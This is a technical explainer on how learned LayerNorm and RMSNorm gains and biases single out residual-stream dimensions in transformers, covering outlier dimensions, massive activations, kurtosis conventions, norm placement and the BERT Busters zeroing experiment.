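# How learned LayerNorm and RMSNorm gains single out dimensions of the residual stream

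## Residual streams, normalization layers and privileged dimensions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is several thousand in a large model. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, small feed-forward networks, process each token separately. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

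Along the way, the vectors pass through normalization layers, which rescale them to a standard size. The two common types, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, also multiply each of the d numbers by its own learned factor, called the gain. In trained transformers, a few of the d positions hold values many times larger than the rest, and they are the same positions for almost any text. Most parts of a transformer give no reason for one position to differ from another, but the gains could. This makes them an obvious possible cause, especially since researchers found that zeroing a few normalization parameters badly damages BERT-style models (an early family of transformers). How much of the pattern the gains actually explain depends on some definitions.

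### The residual stream

An attention or MLP layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes an output and adds it on. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write the update for the common "pre-norm" design, where a norm sits on the input to each layer, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the attention and MLP computation of block $\ell$. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream, and each of its $d$ numbers is called a coordinate or dimension.

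There is a good argument that individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no meaning of their own. Every operation that reads from the stream or writes to it does so through an arbitrary full-rank matrix (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*). If a layer reads the stream by computing $W h$, we can choose any invertible matrix $M$, store $M h$ in place of $h$, and replace $W$ with $W M^{-1}$. The layer's result is unchanged, since $W M^{-1} M h = W h$. If we also multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $M$, the whole network computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate now holds a mixture of the old ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states this as a formal proposition for an idealized class of networks.

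Real transformers are not quite in that class, because their norms depend on the length of the vector, which a general $M$ changes but a rotation preserves. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, describes the symmetry that remains, called rotation symmetry. If we rotate the stream by one matrix $R$ and make the matching change to every matrix that touches the stream, from the embeddings to the output head, the function stays the same. We must use the same $R$ everywhere, since all the layers add into one shared sum, and the norms must treat all directions alike.

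If a model's basis is arbitrary, a strong feature (a property of the input that the model represents as a direction) should be spread across the coordinates, with each getting roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude. In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues examined, d was 1,280, so the expected share is about 3%. But in a typical layer, they found 20 to 60 coordinates with absolute values above 6, far out in the tails of the distribution, so something had made the model favor some coordinates over others.

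### Normalizer, gain and bias

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two norms. For a vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across its d coordinates,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

All coordinates share $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but each has its own gain $g_i$ and its own bias $b_i$. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean did little good and dropped it, along with the bias in the version that language models now use:

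$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}$$

When the mean is zero, the two fractions are equal. Each formula starts with a normalizer, which has no learned parameters, and then applies the gain and bias. In RMSNorm, the normalizer puts every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. Training normally starts with every gain at 1 and every bias at 0, so the norm initially equals the normalizer.

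A four-coordinate example shows the separate effects of the normalizer, the gains and the bias. The vector $x = (1, 1, 7, 7)$ has a root mean square of 5, so RMSNorm without gains returns $(0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4)$. Gains of $(1, 1, 0.1, 3)$ change this to $(0.2, 0.2, 0.14, 4.2)$, and the last two coordinates, which were equal in the input, now differ by a factor of thirty. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4 from the same vector and divides by the standard deviation of 3, which gives $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$. The same gains turn that into $(-1, -1, 0.1, 3)$. Adding a bias of $(0, 5, 0, 0)$ gives $(-1, 4, 0.1, 3)$, which separates the first two coordinates even though they were also equal in the input.

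The example also illustrates that RMSNorm's normalizer commutes with rotations but unequal gains do not. Rotating the last two coordinates of $x$ by 45 degrees turns $(7, 7)$ into roughly $(9.9, 0)$. The root mean square is still 5, so the normalizer's output is simply rotated by the same angle. With the gains applied, the pair comes out as $(0.14, 4.2)$ before the rotation, with a length of about 4.2, and as roughly $(0.2, 0)$ after it, about a twentieth as long.

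LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. This treats all coordinates alike but singles out one direction, so LayerNorm falls slightly short of full rotation symmetry even without its gains and biases. To remove both sources of asymmetry, Elhage and colleagues used a single-scale norm, which has no mean subtraction and one learned multiplier shared by all coordinates, and is therefore the same operation in any rotated basis.

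### Three senses of "privileged"

The term "privileged basis" comes from interpretability research, where the practical question is whether it makes sense to inspect coordinates one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special. The standard example is an activation function applied to each coordinate separately. MLP layers have a privileged basis in this sense, but the paper lists the residual stream as an example without one. Later papers use the term in two other senses, and much of the apparent disagreement about normalization comes from mixing up these senses.

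Architectural privilege is a property of a model's equations, so one can check for it without training anything. The check is to rotate the residual stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and see whether the model keeps the same form. It does if the norm has a single scale, but not if it has ordinary per-dimension gains. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these gains among the things that prevent a rotation of the stream from being absorbed. On this reading, the residual stream of a standard transformer does have a privileged basis, if only because of its norms, and the 2022 classification is a slight simplification.

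Training can single out dimensions even when the model's equations treat all directions alike. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so its result depends on the basis in which the weights are stored. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tests this on a small matrix-recovery problem, with the data and starting point held fixed. Plain gradient descent reached the same matrix in the original and rotated coordinates, to within a relative error of $10^{-15}$, while Adam reached matrices that differed by about a third of their size. Adam's result changed only when a rotation mixed the coordinates, not when they were reordered or had their signs flipped. The rotated runs recovered the target about as well on average, so the basis affected which solution Adam reached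 but not, on average, how good it was. Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded that Adam is the reason some dimensions of the residual stream are privileged.

The last sense of privilege concerns the activations. To measure it, one runs the trained model on text and checks whether the stored coordinates look different from random directions. The other two senses don't determine the result. Unequal treatment by the architecture encourages features to align with coordinates, but *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that they often don't. A model whose equations are fully symmetric may still come out of training with a few enormous coordinates.

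Chance seems to determine which coordinates become enormous. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model twice, changing only the random seed, and the dominant coordinate was number 207 in one run and 263 in the other. Three seeds of Pythia-410m, a public research model, had no overlap among their top three coordinates. These measurements cover only the token position with the largest activations, but they fit the formulas above. Because all gains start at 1, the norm treats coordinates separately but initially favours none of them, so any preference has to emerge during training.

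### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Much of what researchers know about oversized coordinates comes from work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. One huge value stretches the range the bits must cover and leaves less precision for the others. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions. A 13-billion-parameter model had up to 150,000 outlying values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in at most seven coordinates. At the 6.7-billion scale, setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

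*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion than 6% of positions. A last-layer coordinate qualifies if its median activation over 50,000 text samples is in the top 1% of all values in that layer, which makes it extreme for at least half of the inputs. Eight models with 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates each had between 4 and 38 that qualified. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers, so the set can change with depth even though it hardly changes with the input. From here on, an outlier dimension means a fixed coordinate whose activations are far larger than the others' across most tokens, which is close to the paper's definition.

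Massive activations are distinct from outlier dimensions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as single values, each at one coordinate and one token, that exceed 100 and are at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,000, against a median of 0.2. At most four of some 40,000 values were massive activations, and they appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. By the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, none of which carried massive activations.

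Massive activations and outlier dimensions can occur in the same coordinates. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, who call outlier dimensions "residual sinks", report that coordinate 1423 in Qwen3-235B is massive on the first token and also large on most others. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that the same channels in GPT-2 Medium stand out at every position, with the most extreme values on the first token. But outlier dimensions can also occur without massive activations. The residual stream of Qwen3-Next, whose attention layers contain an extra gate, never exceeds 38.5 and has essentially no massive activations, yet its coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all the others across tokens. Extending an explanation of one phenomenon to the other therefore requires separate evidence.

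### Kurtosis

Counting outliers requires a threshold, and a threshold that suits one model can be wrong for the next. Many papers use kurtosis instead, a standard measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector $x$ with mean $\mu$,

$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power in the numerator of kurtosis lets a single large coordinate dominate it. Kaul and colleagues show that for a vector made of one dominant coordinate plus Gaussian noise, kurtosis grows in proportion to d, the number of dimensions. Multiplying the whole vector by a nonzero constant doesn't change its kurtosis.

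Gaussian numbers have a kurtosis of 3, and Elhage and colleagues explain why activations should have the same kurtosis when the basis is arbitrary. The usual way to draw a random direction in d dimensions is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale them to unit length, which works because a Gaussian cloud has the same shape from every angle. The coordinates of a random direction therefore look like a Gaussian sample. An activation vector is a sum of many features, each a multiple of its own direction, and if all of those directions are random, the sum is Gaussian as well. Its kurtosis should then be about 3 when averaged over enough tokens to smooth out the noise. In their own model, Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in the residual stream, but almost exactly 3 after applying one fixed random rotation to the same activations.

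Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion using the central limit theorem. When a dense rotation-like matrix mixes d independent coordinates, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and the departure from the Gaussian value shrinks by a factor of order d. Their lemma assumes all coordinates start with equal variance, which outlier dimensions violate; the random-direction argument does not need that assumption. They also prove that the residual connection prevents this shrinkage, because it carries each coordinate forward unmixed.

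A kurtosis well above 3 is good evidence that the activations have privileged dimensions. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence that they don't, because features aligned with coordinates would also give 3 if their strengths were Gaussian.

Unfortunately the literature reports three different quantities under the one name. Some papers give the formula above. Others subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, so that a Gaussian scores 0. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, do something else again. They first compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, $s_j$, and then take

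$$\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

without subtracting a mean. This runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to d, when one dwarfs everything else. Gaussian activations of equal variance score close to 1 here, because averaging over tokens evens the coordinates out. Leaving out the mean makes little difference in practice, according to He and colleagues, who checked.

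The table works out two cases for a vector of 1,000 coordinates.

| Convention | All coordinates Gaussian, equal variance | One coordinate fixed at 20, the rest Gaussian with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis over one token's coordinates | 3 | about 83 |
| Excess kurtosis over one token's coordinates | 0 | about 80 |
| Kurtosis of per-coordinate root mean squares | 1 | about 82 |

The three nearly agree when outliers are severe. The confusion arises at low values, which are what papers report after removing outliers. Kaul and colleagues report reducing kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an excess kurtosis of 0.04, against 1,818.56 in standard models. Both results are essentially Gaussian, although 3.1 is nearly eighty times 0.04, because excess kurtosis subtracts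 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian.

The conventions also respond differently to rare extremes. Suppose that a model is 4,096 coordinates wide with a median magnitude of 0.2, and that one coordinate reaches 2,000 on a single token out of 4,096 but is ordinary on the rest. That token's kurtosis cannot go much above 4,096, so it raises the average over all tokens by about 1, from 3 to roughly 4. The coordinate's root mean square is 2,000 divided by 64, or about 31, which is some hundred times the typical value, and the measure of He and colleagues comes out above 2,000. One massive activation can therefore produce a very high score on their measure even when the model has no outlier dimension.

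## How a gain or a bias singles out a coordinate

Only some of the steps in a norm depend on the basis. To see which, it helps to write LayerNorm with each step separate, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \text{diag}(g)\,N(Px) + b, \qquad N(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here $\text{diag}(g)$ is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, and $Px$ is $x$ minus its mean. RMSNorm uses the same formula without $P$ and $b$.

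The test for a step $f$ is whether rotating before it and rotating after it give the same answer, $f(Rx) = R f(x)$. If that holds for every rotation $R$, the step works identically in every orthonormal basis. (Sign flips and mirror images count as rotations here, since they also preserve lengths.)

### Division by the root mean square

The root mean square of a vector is its length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and a rotation doesn't change lengths. So

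$$N(Rx) = \frac{Rx}{\text{RMS}(Rx)} = \frac{Rx}{\text{RMS}(x)} = R\,N(x)$$

Software adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on compressing vision transformers, includes this constant in its derivation. The result still holds because the denominator still depends only on the vector's length. *KroQuant* (2026) checked the result numerically on 32 random vectors of 64 coordinates each. Rotating the vectors, applying RMSNorm and rotating back gave the same output as RMSNorm alone, to within a rounding error of 0.0000017.

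### Gains

A gain vector passes the test, $\text{diag}(g)\,R = R\,\text{diag}(g)$ for every rotation $R$, only if all its entries are equal. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i R_{ij}$ on the left side and $R_{ij}\,g_j$ on the right, and these agree only if $R_{ij} = 0$ or $g_i = g_j$. For any two coordinates, some rotation has $R_{ij} \neq 0$, so every pair of gains must match. *QuaRot* (2024), a quantization method built on rotations, therefore requires that no rescaling happen inside the norm. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which needs a transformer that can run on rotated inputs, gives its RMSNorm a single scalar parameter.

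Two coordinates are enough to see what goes wrong. Take $g = (0.5, 4)$ and rotate the basis by 45 degrees. In the new basis, the same operation is

$$R\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}R^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & -1.75 \\ -1.75 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

(Rotating the other way makes the off-diagonal entries positive.) The new matrix still stretches one direction by 4 and shrinks the perpendicular one by half, since $2.25 + 1.75 = 4$ and $2.25 - 1.75 = 0.5$. But those directions now lie between the coordinate axes, so no pair of gains can reproduce the matrix. Keeping only its diagonal would give both coordinates a gain of 2.25, which loses the distinction between the stretched and shrunk directions.

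A norm with unequal gains does not generally keep its form under rotation. Its $d$ gains form a diagonal matrix, which rotation generally turns into a full $d \times d$ matrix that $d$ gains cannot describe. If all the gains differ, the matrix stays diagonal only under rotations that reorder coordinates or flip their signs.

A single gain can strongly scale a feature that lies along its coordinate, but it has little effect on a feature spread over thousands of coordinates. If a feature lies exactly along one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional stream and the gain there is 4, the norm makes the feature four times as strong and leaves its direction unchanged. If the feature is instead spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, the same gain increases its length by less than 0.2%. For features at intermediate angles, the gain also changes the direction. In the two-coordinate example, a feature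 at 45 degrees comes out at about 83 degrees, nearly parallel to the coordinate with the larger gain.

When a weight matrix is applied to the norm's output, it can absorb the gain, and it can amplify any direction, whether or not that direction aligns with a coordinate. Gains in that position therefore don't expand the set of functions the model can compute. If they pull features toward coordinates, they must do so by changing how training proceeds.

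Training does treat the gains separately. Zhang and Sennrich derive the gradients for RMSNorm, and for one token they are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,N(x)_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ is the norm's output. Each gain's gradient depends on the value of its own coordinate, multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to that coordinate's output. These products will not be exactly equal for all $i$, so although the gains start out equal, the first update already makes them unequal.

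### Biases

A bias behaves differently. Rotating the norm's output gives

$$R\,\big(\text{diag}(g)\,N(x) + b\big) = R\,\text{diag}(g)\,N(x) + Rb$$

and $Rb$ is again a list of $d$ numbers that the norm adds to every token's vector. A model that can store $b$ can store $Rb$ just as well. For instance, the bias $(0, 5)$ becomes about $(-3.5, 3.5)$ after a 45-degree rotation. A gain vector would have to turn into a full matrix, but a bias vector remains a bias vector, so adding one doesn't make the architecture favor any coordinate.

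The learned values of a bias may still favor one coordinate. The bias $(0, 5)$ is entirely in the second coordinate, but a 45-degree rotation spreads it equally across both. If a trained model has a bias concentrated in a few coordinates, neither the form of the bias nor the formula for its gradient explains why. The gradient $\partial L/\partial b$ is the gradient at the norm's output, which rotates along with the basis. The formula for $\partial L/\partial g$, however, multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and that product does not rotate with the basis. The likelier explanations for a concentrated bias are Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately, and the gains next to the bias.

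A concentrated bias would also produce a different kind of outlier than a gain. A gain multiplies the coordinate, so a value that varies around zero across tokens still does, only more widely, whereas a bias adds the same number on every token. If $b_i$ is 30 and the normalized values are around 1, coordinate $i$ will be close to 30 for any text. That looks very much like an outlier dimension if the model stores the norm's output in the residual stream, which depends on where the norm sits.

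### Mean subtraction

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes mean subtraction as a projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, the all-ones direction. This projection commutes with a rotation exactly when the rotation maps $\mathbf{1}$ to itself or to its opposite. This condition excludes most rotations but allows every rotation within the $(d - 1)$-dimensional hyperplane and every reordering of the coordinates.

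The all-ones direction is spread evenly across all coordinates, so it makes the same angle with every coordinate axis (89.1 degrees in 4,096 dimensions). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) correctly states that mean subtraction breaks rotation symmetry, but mean subtraction does not distinguish coordinate 1,415 from coordinate 1,416.

*KroQuant* also ran its rotation check on LayerNorm and found a maximum error of 0.92, where normalized values are typically around 1. That was the largest error among 2,048 entries, in vectors with only 64 coordinates. For Gaussian inputs, the typical error from removing the wrong direction is about $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 0.18 for 64 coordinates and 0.02 for 4,096. *ARO* rotated all the weights of a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters and found that the predicted next-token distributions barely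 changed, even when LayerNorm replaced RMSNorm. A trained model with a large mean component could behave differently. Most recent language models avoid this error because they use RMSNorm, which subtracts no mean. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families all use it.

In LayerNorm, the gains change the direction along which the output cannot vary. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, prove that this direction is $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$. The normalized coordinates add up to zero, and multiplying each output by $1/g_i$ undoes the gain, so the weighted sum of the outputs is also zero, or a constant if there is a bias. Shirodkar and Narayanan compared the prediction with measured activations in 14 architectures at random initialization. All nine LayerNorm models matched it to four decimal places,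 and none of the five RMSNorm models had such a direction. Since gains normally start at 1, this is close to a test of the all-ones direction itself.

Unequal gains can tilt this direction toward a coordinate. With the gains $(1, 1, 0.1, 3)$ from the earlier four-coordinate example, the direction is $(1, 1, 10, 0.33)$, and the third coordinate accounts for 98% of its squared length. In a 4,096-dimensional model whose other gains are 1, a single gain would have to fall to about 1/64 for its coordinate to account for half of the squared length. Mean subtraction and gains together can therefore single out a coordinate, but that coordinate has a tiny gain and its output barely varies, which makes it the opposite of an outlier.

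### Three places to put the norm

Whether a gain changes the residual stream or only what a layer reads from it depends on the norm's position. Write $F$ for a sublayer (attention or MLP) and $h$ for the stream, and leave out the bias. The three basic designs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pre-norm:} \quad & h_{\text{new}} = h + F\big(g \odot N(h)\big) \\
\text{post-norm:} \quad & h_{\text{new}} = g \odot N\big(h + F(h)\big) \\
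\text{output norm:} \quad & h_{\text{new}} = h + g \odot N\big(F(h)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. With LayerNorm, $N$ also subtracts the mean.

A toy calculation shows how much the position matters. Suppose the stream starts at $(3, 3)$, every norm has gains $(1, 10)$, and every sublayer outputs $(1, 1)$ regardless of its input.

| Placement | After one sublayer | After two | Ratio of the coordinates after two |
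|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | (4, 4) | (5, 5) | 1 |
| Output norm | (4, 13) | (5, 23) | 4.6 |
| Post-norm | (1, 10) | (0.25, 13.9) | 55 |

In a pre-norm model, the gain multiplies only the copy of the stream that the sublayer reads. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) points out that the norm never transforms the stream itself. The gain's real effect, which the toy calculation leaves out, is to change the sublayer's output by giving it $(1, 10)$ as input instead of $(1, 1)$. But that output passes through the sublayer's own weight matrices, so amplifying coordinate $i$ in the input gives no particular reason for coordinate $i$ to grow in the output. A pre-norm bias also affects only the copy that the sublayer reads.

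The indirect route to the stream goes through training. Writing $y$ for the norm's output again, the gradient that passes back through the norm to coordinate $i$ of the stream is

$$\frac{1}{\text{RMS}(h)}\left(g_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} - N(h)_i\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\,N(h)_j\right)$$

The first term is proportional to $g_i$, so a large gain makes the loss more sensitive to coordinate $i$ and changes the training signal for all the earlier layers that write there. Those layers might write more into the coordinate because later layers read it strongly, or less because a small value is now enough. Adam makes the outcome harder to predict because it divides out much of any constant difference in gradient size. Inferring large values in the stream from pre-norm gains therefore requires evidence about what the layers learned to write.

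Most current open models use this pre-norm design. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined the gains of 16 open models and classified Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS as pre-norm. These models apply one more norm after the last layer, just before the unembedding. Activations recorded after that final norm are scaled by its gains, although the residual stream before it is not.

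In a **post-norm** model, the gain multiplies the stored vector, including everything that earlier layers wrote. The next norm multiplies the result again, so even modest differences between gains can compound into a large effect. For example, suppose a model has 12 layers with two norms each, and one coordinate's gain is 1.2 in every norm while all the others are 1. If the sublayers add nothing, that coordinate grows by a factor of $1.2^{24}$, or about 80, relative to the rest. Real sublayers do add to the stream and can learn to counteract this growth. Normalization also limits it, because no normalized coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. The bias is added directly to the stream too, so a large $b_i$ is enough to make coordinate $i$ large on every token.

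The original transformer used post-norm, and so does BERT. Large language models have mostly abandoned it because it trains badly at scale. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models of each kind and measured an evaluation loss of 5.38 for post-norm against 3.29 for pre-norm. There are exceptions. The neural network of the chess program Leela, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies, uses a variant called DeepNorm:

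$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha h + F(h)\big)$$

In Leela's 15-layer network, $\alpha \approx 2.34$ gives the old stream more weight in the sum, but the gain still multiplies the whole sum. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) is an attempt to make post-norm work in deep models.

**Output norm.** An output norm scales each sublayer's contribution just before it is added to the stream. It doesn't rescale what the stream already contains, so the gains don't compound as they do in post-norm. Kim and colleagues observe that if each normalized write has roughly constant variance, the variance of the stream grows by that amount per write. We can apply the same reasoning to a single coordinate. If its normalized outputs have a variance of about 1 before the gain and are uncorrelated across sublayers, each write adds about $g_i^2$ to the coordinate's variance. After 64 writes, a coordinate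 with a gain of 10 throughout has a standard deviation of 80, compared with 8 for a coordinate with a gain of 1. If the writes always have the same sign, the values grow faster, but the ratio is still 10.

The Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 are the main example. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a comparison of 40 technical reports, records that OLMo 2 moved the norm from the input of each sublayer to its output. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) report in *Cracks in the Foundation* that Olmo 3 kept it there. They also found that their training runs with this placement consistently diverged without additional norms on the queries and keys inside attention. The gains of those additional norms multiply the queries and keys, not the residual stream.

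Other models put norms on both sides of each sublayer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g^{\text{out}} \odot N\big(F(g^{\text{in}} \odot N(h))\big)$$

The input gain then behaves as in pre-norm, and the output gain behaves as just described. Srivastava and Kanan put Gemma 2 and GLM-4 in this group, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds Gemma 3. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another such model, in which the input gains start at 1 and the output gains at $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. This keeps the combined size of all the writes roughly independent of depth. The smaller starting value favors no coordinate, because every coordinate starts with the same output gain.

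Papers name these designs inconsistently. Srivastava and Kanan call OLMo 2 "Post-Norm", although a footnote explains that its norm acts before the addition. Kim and colleagues count it as "Peri-LN", their term for norms on both sides of a sublayer, because they think the norms on queries and keys do much the same job as an input norm. Bertsch and colleagues say "post-sublayer-norm", and *ArchSpace* (2026) lists Olmo 3 under "reordered RMSNorm". A result about "post-norm gains" could therefore concern a gain that multiplies the whole stream or one that multiplies a single write, and only the equation shows which. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the plain residual connection with "hyper-connections", which carry several parallel streams and mix them, so a gain's path through that model must be traced separately.

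Trained models can depend heavily on their output norms. When Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) removed these norms from Gemma 3 models in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, the residual stream collapsed. But removing a norm takes away both the normalizer and the gains, so the experiment can't separate the effects of losing each.

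## Zeroing LayerNorm weights in BERT-style models

A more selective experiment than removing a whole norm leaves the normalizer in place and changes the gains and biases at only a few coordinates. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) did this to BERT and several related models, and found that zeroing 48 of the roughly 110 million parameters in BERT-base seriously damages the model. Much of the suspicion of normalization parameters began with this paper. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues cited it among others when they attributed BERT's fixed-position outliers primarily to the weights and biases of LayerNorm.

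BERT processes a whole passage at once and is trained to predict masked tokens. BERT-base has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. Each layer has two norms, one after attention and one after the MLP. Kovaleva and colleagues call the second the output LayerNorm. Since BERT is a post-norm model, this norm's gains and biases act on the residual stream itself.

### Selecting the dimensions

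For each layer, Kovaleva and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the output LayerNorm's gains and, separately, of its biases. They counted a dimension as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, both its gain and its bias were at least three standard deviations from their means. The rule uses the parameters, not the activations, and a gain can qualify by being either unusually small or unusually large.

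If the parameters were Gaussian, about two of 768 would fall outside three standard deviations by chance. In each layer of BERT-base, 4 to 24 gains and 2 to 9 biases fall outside that range, but only dimensions 308 and 381 (counting from zero) pass both parts of the rule. According to the values in the paper's appendix, 308 meets the condition in eight of the twelve layers and 381 in seven.

The same rule worked for BERT-medium, BERT-small and the multilingual mBERT. For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, Kovaleva and colleagues required a third of the layers instead of half. For RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture, they lowered the threshold to two standard deviations because its gains were distributed somewhat differently. The appendix lists the unusual positions for each component of each model. For RoBERTa's output LayerNorm, it lists nine among the biases and none among the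 gains, so the biases seem to be mainly what singles out its dimensions.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, call the original definition "not entirely formal". Some dimensions with extreme parameters were harmless, so they added a requirement that zeroing the dimension do at least five times more damage than usual on a test task. Adjusting thresholds for each model could also let researchers find whatever they are looking for, but when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed every dimension in turn, a few stood out clearly from the rest.

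The selected dimensions also have unusual activations. In a brief experiment, Kovaleva and colleagues found that up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in these dimensions. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, started from the activations and found the same two RoBERTa coordinates, 77 and 588. Coordinate 588 held the largest value in every token vector they examined, and coordinate 77 held the smallest in 88% of them. In BERT-base they found coordinate 557 instead of 308 or 381. They may have used a different copy of the model, since Kovaleva and colleagues report that two published versions of BERT-base have outliers in different dimensions and with opposite signs.

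Values this consistent across tokens match the definition of an outlier dimension. Qiu and colleagues write that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations in newer models, but massive activations occur on only a few tokens.

### The intervention

Kovaleva and colleagues set the gain and bias to zero at the chosen dimension in the output LayerNorm of every layer. Each layer's output is then zero in that dimension, whatever the input. In BERT-base this changes 24 parameters per dimension, two in each of the 12 layers.

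In the next layer, attention can write to the zeroed coordinate again, and the norm after attention still has its original gain and bias, so the MLP receives a nonzero value there. The output LayerNorm then sets the coordinate back to zero. Puccetti and colleagues note that zeroing the output LayerNorm's gain and bias at a coordinate is equivalent to zeroing that coordinate in the layer's output, which limits what can be concluded about causes from the experiment.

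The same dimensions often stand out in other parts of the model. For example, dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base have unusual rows in the MLP output matrices. In preliminary tests, zeroing the outlier weights in the linear layers or the input embeddings made no significant difference. However, zeroing a row in a matrix that writes to the stream is a weaker intervention, because it only stops one layer from adding to the coordinate. The coordinate keeps the value it already had, and the norm still adds its bias.

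### Damage to language modelling

Kovaleva and colleagues measured the effect on Wikipedia text with 15% of the tokens masked. The table gives the cross-entropy losses that *BERT Busters* reports, where lower is better. The "one random" column averages over the non-outlier dimensions, and the last column averages over 1,000 random draws, each with as many dimensions as the model has outliers.

| Model | Unchanged | One random | Most damaging outlier | All outliers (number) | As many random |
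|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 (2) | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.87 | 3.21 (2) | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 (2) | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 (3) | 2.29 |
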